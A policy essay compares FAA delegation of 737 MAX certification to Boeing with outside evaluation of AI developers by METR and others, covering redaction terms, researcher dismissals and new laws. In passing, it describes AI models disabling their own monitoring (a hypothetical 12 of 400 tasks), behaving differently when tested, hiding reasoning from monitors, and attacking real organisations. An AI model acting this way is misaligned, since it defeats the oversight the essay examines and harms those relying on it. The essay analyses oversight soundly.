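Congress has allowed some delegation of aviation certification since the 1920s. The main form for companies is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created through *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

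A company applies to the FAA by describing the functions it wants to perform, its structure and its proposed procedures. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the FAA may approve the application only if the company has enough qualified staff and there is a need for the delegation. The FAA must also approve a manual that sets out what the company may do, how it appoints people and what experience each position requires.

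The company then selects at least two of its people to form an ODA unit. The 2005 rules let it appoint these members by following the approved manual. Since January 2022, the FAA must also approve each new member at companies that design aircraft or engines, under the U.S. Code section *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*.

The company pays the members, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work. According to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, they typically communicate with the FAA through an ODA administrator, who is also a company employee. The company must give members enough authority and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. This is difficult when a member also has an ordinary engineering job and their promotion depends on a manager who wants the design approved.

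The FAA can reserve any finding for itself, and no ODA unit member may issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved. The ODA regulations don't list which safety findings the FAA must reserve, so it can choose well only if it already knows which parts of a design are dangerous.

After delegating certification work to a company, the FAA can inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and for any reason. The company must monitor problems in service and report any condition that could make an aircraft unsafe. The FAA can also suspend or end the authorisation for any reason, though if it ended Boeing's, it would not have the staff to do the work itself.

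### MCAS and what the FAA did not know

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which made it aerodynamically unstable in some critical situations. Boeing also added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the software relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

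In October 2018, false readings from one sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same kind of fault triggered MCAS four times during a six-minute Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

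Boeing first designed its MCAS software to act relatively mildly in high-speed turns, then adapted it for low-speed flight and made it much more aggressive. The FAA left much of the certification work to Boeing's unit. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS prevented it from properly assessing what Boeing proposed. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

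Investigators differed on how much to blame Boeing for this. The inspector general described "communication gaps". The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. Jurist's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the report's five main factors.

Boeing's classification of the hazard also mattered. Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how severe its effects could be, and a more severe rating requires more analysis and usually more backup equipment. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The House committee describes a test scenario in which a Boeing pilot found that a 10-second delay in responding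 would be catastrophic.

An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it decides how close a model is to a capability threshold. If it underestimates how close the model is, the model gets less testing, and the evidence that would correct the mistake may never appear.

The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The House committee took this as proof that the system was broken, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed within five months. The international reviewers concluded more generally that rules cannot cover every interaction in a complex system, so an aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe.

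### Pressure on unit members

Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international review found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees with FAA authority to approve design changes. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general described an engineer who worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf. The inspector general concluded that Boeing's process and structure did not make unit members independent enough.

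Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that alleged undue pressure or interference, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. For comparison, Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 Boeing 737s was worth $22 billion. A $1.21 million penalty is unlikely to change how a manager treats an engineer who is delaying a programme.

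The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing also inappropriately influenced simulator tests run by the FAA's own staff, which measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, when both organisations were under intense scrutiny. A manufacturer can therefore affect the result of a test even when the regulator runs it.

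### Independence, information and expertise

These findings show that the people doing the checks were under pressure, but they don't link the approval of MCAS to a particular threat. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether a fully independent engineer with the same documents and time would have caught the problem.

| Finding | Main kind of failure | Would independence alone have helped? |
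|---|---|---|
| Boeing put pressure on unit members | Independence | Yes |
| An engineer approved a design after working on it | Independence | Yes |
| FAA staff did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS | Information | Little |
| The FAA assigned too few specialists to the new design | Expertise | No |
| Rules covered changes one at a time | Standards | No |
| Boeing withheld information from the FAA | Independence and information | Partly |

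The last row is the hardest to classify. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, so the cause was partly a conflict of interest. But this left the FAA without information that a more independent FAA engineer would also have lacked. A more independent unit member inside Boeing might have had that information and could have told the FAA.

Rules that protect independence can also reduce communication. The international reviewers took no position on whether delegation was desirable, but they recommended examining whether the FAA could make the ODA process less bureaucratic so that it did not stifle communication. Keeping an evaluator at a distance from a developer's engineers may also limit what they tell each other.

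### The 2020 law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve new unit members and also addresses several of the failures in the MAX case. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how a system that acts without a pilot's command could fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical feature of an airliner, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond, though it can make exceptions for routine tasks. Under these rules, the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's assumptions about pilots before delegating the findings on MCAS, but only if it had recognised MCAS as critical.

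The Act also allows larger penalties for undue pressure and defines interference with unit members. Interference includes duties that conflict with delegated work and "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence a member improperly. This definition would be hard to apply to a manager who quietly gives an uncooperative engineer a smaller pay rise.

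### What the 2024 panel found at Boeing

The Act required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and delegation. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel included the manager of the FAA's Boeing office and representatives of unions with members at Boeing, so some members had interests in the outcome. The panel also signed a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing that kept proprietary information out of the report. Even so, it made 27 findings, many of them critical.

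Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business units in 2021, and added an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which determine whom the company sends home first when work is short. Some unit members said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

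The annual audit of unit members had a similar flaw. A member's company supervisor, who had authority over the member's pay and career, helped assess the member's delegated work. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its protections worked, but Boeing did not provide any.

Confidential reporting did not solve the problem. Employees doubted that Boeing's internal reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who could then end up investigating complaints within their own chain of command. The protections also made some employees hesitant to discuss compliance with colleagues in the unit, and led some to see heated technical arguments as interference.

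FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA oversight team and the unit member, a Boeing employee, without consulting either. In those cases, the Boeing employee had apparently been stricter than the FAA managers. Letting a company's employees report directly to the regulator therefore helps only if the regulator supports the employees who do so.

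### The position in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking Boeing's progress, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In June 2026, more than seven years after the first MAX crash, two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open, including one to update the rule for changed designs.

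The FAA continues to delegate certification work. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, reports that new FAA procedures will eventually replace some individual designees with organisations, because organisations are more efficient to manage.

In September 2025 the FAA also announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. These certificates cover individual aircraft, not designs. Alternating lets the FAA compare the defects its inspectors find with those Boeing's inspectors find, somewhat like the back-checks in Gujarat. This check is weaker than Gujarat's, however, because factory staff know in advance which weeks are the FAA's and could prepare the aircraft more carefully for them.

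### Conditions that could carry over to AI

A regulator could approve the employees at an AI developer who rule out dangerous capabilities, after checking their skills and financial interests. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate appoints the members of the group that recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold. An AI developer probably needs far fewer such people than the 1,000 at Boeing, so a small agency could vet each one, though vetting can't protect them after they are appointed.

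That protection would have to cover decisions about pay, promotion and redundancy as well as threats, and the managers responsible for a release should have no say in those decisions. Employees' shares are a further problem, because someone with a large stake in the company could lose money by delaying a model even if no manager found out who had objected.

Employees would also need a way to contact the regulator directly. An embedded evaluator could also relay their concerns to the regulator, if its contract allowed this. The regulator would have to respond to employees and record its reasons when its managers overruled its specialists.

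The regulator could make the most serious findings itself, such as whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical tier, and leave the lower tiers to approved employees. The MCAS case suggests that if the developer alone judges which models are close to the upper tier, the regulator may never learn that it should have stepped in. The regulator would therefore need the developer's test results and some evidence of its own before deciding what to delegate.

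Mandatory incident reporting would help with dangers that nobody predicted. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the controls it was moving. The captain reported the warnings but not how the crew had regained control, so the next crew did not know. Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A duty to report such incidents, including how staff stopped them, could warn other developers earlier.

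Reports help little if the regulator responds too weakly. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. It did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation has detailed requirements that apply to every manufacturer. Boeing's unit members had to decide whether a design met the FAA's standards, whereas AI developers largely write their own capability thresholds. Giving a developer's employee legal authority to find that a model complies would achieve little if the developer could rewrite the requirement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors should assess companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, but much of the industry's best practice is still developing.

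Aircraft engineers can also test many known failures directly, for example by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator and timing how long pilots take to respond. AI evaluators have no comparable list of the ways a model could help someone build a weapon, and a better prompt may reveal an ability that every earlier test missed. AI models also sometimes behave differently because they are being tested, whereas aircraft don't.

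The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet, which gives manufacturers a reason to take its employees' questions seriously. No American regulator has the same power over the release of AI models. Without that power, official approval of a developer's testers could make their conclusions look more authoritative, even though the developer could still ignore any it disliked.

The FAA also had far more time than METR, which had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received its certificate four years and eight months later, in March 2017, and the FAA still failed to understand MCAS in that time.

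## Evaluators inside AI companies and control over publication

METR first tested unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, which require an evaluator to keep what it learns secret. METR described the work as "informal pilots" or research collaborations, correcting people who had taken the tests for audits. It said it had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the results to affect a release.

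METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the centre could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the released version. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in METR's tests. A reassuring result from METR would therefore have applied to a weaker model than the one people were using.

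By June 2026, METR could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post first. Other evaluators work under similar terms. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

### How the terms change what readers learn

A developer with an approval right can block an evaluator's report, while one with a redaction right can only remove parts of it. The difference shrinks if the developer can redact anything non-public, because almost all evidence from inside a company is non-public. It then matters a lot whether the evaluator may tell readers that something was removed and how important it was.

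Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model turned off its own monitoring in 12 of 400 internal tasks, and that staff had known for two months without fixing the problem. The evaluator concludes that the risk is low but rising. The table shows what could reach the public.

| Terms | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Nothing, perhaps not even that a test took place |
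| Approval right | The full finding, nothing, or a softer version that the developer would accept |
| Broad redaction right, with no comment allowed | That the risk is low but rising |
| Broad redaction right, with a statement about redactions | The same conclusion, and a warning that important evidence is missing |
| Narrow redaction right that the evaluator may dispute | The conclusion, probably the two-month delay, and any objection the evaluator has to the cuts |

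A developer's right to approve a report can change it even if the developer never refuses anything, because the evaluator has a reason to write what the developer will accept. Some of that pressure exists when the developer has weaker rights too. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

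Statements about redactions vary in detail. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. A list like this lets readers judge whether the missing material sounds important.

For its report on four developers' internal agents, METR gave a more general assurance that, except where noted, it knew of no other redacted information that was "important to our conclusions". This assurance covers only the questions METR set out to answer. In the example above, the evaluator could honestly say that the two-month delay did not affect its risk estimate, but a reader who wanted to know whether the company responds to warnings would be missing the most important fact.

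A statement about redactions can also fail to address the largest omission. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and its staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

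### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters anonymously that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

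Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

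These replies contradict less of the story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company that defines confidential information broadly enough can control most of a report without approving the text. One of Reuters' sources, familiar with past dealings with the companies, said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

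In an open letter that by then had more than 200 signatures, evaluators asked for protection from retaliation and control over findings. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. In a separate proposal that month for investigating how badly a developer's agents might behave, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

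Private interviews help because employees may not criticise a safety test in front of a manager. Findings about an unreleased model may be of little use once the company has released it or trained its successor, so prompt publication also matters.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A METR staff member had earlier spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring.

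The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share details when the question is important enough. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety if, for example, a developer redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the redesign might not understand why.

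METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

This is the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

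A company might reasonably want to see how a new evaluator handles secrets before trusting it with more of them. But SecureBio's chance of a larger role now depends partly on what Anthropic thinks of SecureBio's review of the company. Anthropic could reduce this problem by saying in advance what would qualify SecureBio for that role, such as a clean security record, and by excluding the review's conclusions from the decision.

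Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no stake in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. An evaluator in the lowest tier lacks the freedom to publish, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays, may not meet the independence requirement either. Anthropic and Faculty, the Accenture business doing the work, had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

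### The first findings from inside Anthropic

METR published the results of its 11-week investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the embedded team. The results are a poor test of the embedded team. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the investigation had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

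The publication terms also differed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to a German translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended substantially on the redacted material. It did both, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

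The effect is clearest in METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Readers would want to see the reasoning behind such an important and uncertain claim, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles.

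Some of the weakest evidence did get published. The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Readers could easily remember the figure without METR's caveat. Redaction can therefore distort a report without making anything in it false, since the details left in may be the least informative.

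METR did publish one finding that was awkward for Anthropic and that it could only have reached with internal access. After reading the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, METR said the public version "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic could redact the evidence for this criticism but not the criticism itself.

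Whether the embedded team could have published more depends on how the two sides defined the categories. One of McCandlish's reasons for the November redactions was that some details could help competitors go faster. If one of the narrow categories covers such details, Anthropic could make many of the same cuts under the new terms, and METR would mainly gain the right to say that it disagreed.

### OpenAI's promise and the dismissals

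OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. About three weeks later the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

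Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Both men believe the real reason was their advocacy for safety. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

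OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor models.

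The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the case involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. On both accounts, contact with outsiders seems to have been part of the reason for the dismissals, at least officially. The dispute is over whether that contact broke the rules, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three if they had been less critical. OpenAI has not published the evidence that could settle it.

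Korbak had an official role as METR's contact and still lost his job, by his account without learning which message OpenAI considered unacceptable. Colleagues who believe him may say less to the next evaluator, and so may those who believe OpenAI, because the company has not explained publicly what it considers unacceptable.

### OpenAI's assessor contracts

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The company offers them source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics, including the three dismissed researchers, still saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled asking colleagues in his last week at OpenAI why evaluators were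 still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. It relies on accounts from Infobae (*OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*, 2026), Zvi and Boise State Public Radio.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
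| Limits on access | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Only agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
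| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo Research may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that managers had dropped a test after a bad result, Apollo would have to find a record of the decision or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, but could not publish what the engineer had said.

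This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But asking OpenAI for confirmation could reveal who had talked, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the matter. The private interviews METR proposed would give employees little protection if the evaluator later had to ask the employer to confirm what was said.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might find problems that no one had thought to mention. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

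The other evaluators' work is also narrow in scope. METR can choose its own priorities within the one training run it will study, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedding evaluators is most valuable for these models, because the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, including a study of how test results influence release decisions.

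### Overload and capture

Access of this kind produces far more material than a small team can read. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details. If an evaluator uses the developer's own models for this work, it relies on the kind of system it is evaluating.

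The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results while also designing its own evaluations.

Suppose a company produces 300 relevant documents a week and the team reads 60 of them at random. The team has an 80% chance of missing a problem that appears in only one document, but only about a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that appears in five. It is therefore more likely to notice a dispute involving several departments than a single engineer's note about a strange result. Employees who can tell the team where to look may help more than extra documents would, so restrictions on talking to them make such problems harder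 to find.

Working in the developer's offices also makes capture more likely, meaning that evaluators gradually adopt the company's point of view. Moore and colleagues' work on auditors suggests that this can happen without anyone noticing. Colleagues outside the team could review its conclusions, but Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, so outside colleagues can check the team's reasoning only from what the team is allowed to tell them. METR could rotate people through the team, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

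### Bank examiners and aviation's unit members

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Resident examiners work for a regulator that can legally demand a bank's records and order it to change its practices. METR has only the powers its agreement with Anthropic gives it, and it cannot stop a training run or a release. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

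Bank examiners and METR also differ in how they use their findings. Examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, but the regulator can act on them without the public reading them. METR has no regulator to act on its findings, so its influence comes mostly from persuading Anthropic or informing the public. Redaction therefore limits METR's influence much more than secrecy limits a bank examiner's. If Anthropic removes the evidence for a warning, that evidence may not reach anyone with power over the company.

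Aviation's unit members are less independent than METR's team in one respect, because the manufacturer pays them and its managers can affect their careers. Anthropic has no such power over METR's staff. But a manufacturer needs its unit members' findings to get an aircraft certified, and American law penalises it for interfering with them, whereas Anthropic can release a model whatever METR finds. At an AI developer, the employees who talk to the evaluators may be the most exposed to pressure. The dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company has punished someone for doing so.

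## What laws and standards require

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under contracts that either company could decline to renew. Laws are starting to require outside checks, but the kind of check varies. A European code of practice calls for outside tests of the model. An Illinois law, the first in America to require an independent audit, has the auditor check whether the company followed the law and its own policy.

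### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet the Act's safety duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary guidance. A developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act another way.

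The safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A signatory must test its model for these dangers and also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it. For a given danger, it can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. A signatory can also skip the outside evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

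The first exemption has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5. The second depends on what the developer offers, since a call offering four days of access and a low fee might well attract nobody. During the drafting, the European think tank interface argued for a very similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption after a four-week search. It hoped a default rule would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter an immature market.

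The code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information and time, but sets no minimum number of days. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and answers without permission, which protects secret test sets from ending up in training data. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and the public may get only a summary. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this to the office.

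The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, so a bad evaluation result does not in itself block a release. But the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaching the EU AI Act.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state legislature in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*) and became law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year.

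Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. But the law sets no thresholds and doesn't require third parties to test any model. A framework that provided for outside tests only when the company thought them useful would seem to satisfy the law.

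Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a virology test, and its new model scores 58%. The company has complied if it ran the test, recorded the score honestly and applied its rule, all of which an auditor can check. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether better prompting would have raised the score to 70%, or whether 60% was a sensible cut-off. An audit like this can catch a developer hiding a result, but it will do little if the developer's tests never found the capability.

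Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That description fits the company's controls, which the auditor must assess in detail, but it would be too generous if applied to the tests themselves.

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can ban note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The law does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or use the model. Its whistleblower section protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Private evaluators are not on that list, so the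 section would not obviously help someone in Tomek Korbak's position, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can ask for the report, but that copy may also be redacted. The law gives the auditor no right to comment publicly on the redactions, a right METR has under its agreement with Anthropic.

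A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. A critical audit report does not automatically affect a model's release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer could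 comply by truthfully reporting that none took part.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American text is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which contains two outside checks. One is an annual compliance audit copied almost word for word from Illinois, with some improvements. The auditor would get access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer pass the audit by complying with an empty one.

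The other check applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier reassuring finding no longer held.

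Under the bill's unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, which requires more than expertise in virology or security testing. A model with very large expected benefits could also pass despite posing a considerable risk.

Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, which would leave less room to negotiate softer wording. The verifier would have to describe any serious limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, much as the FAA can ground aircraft.

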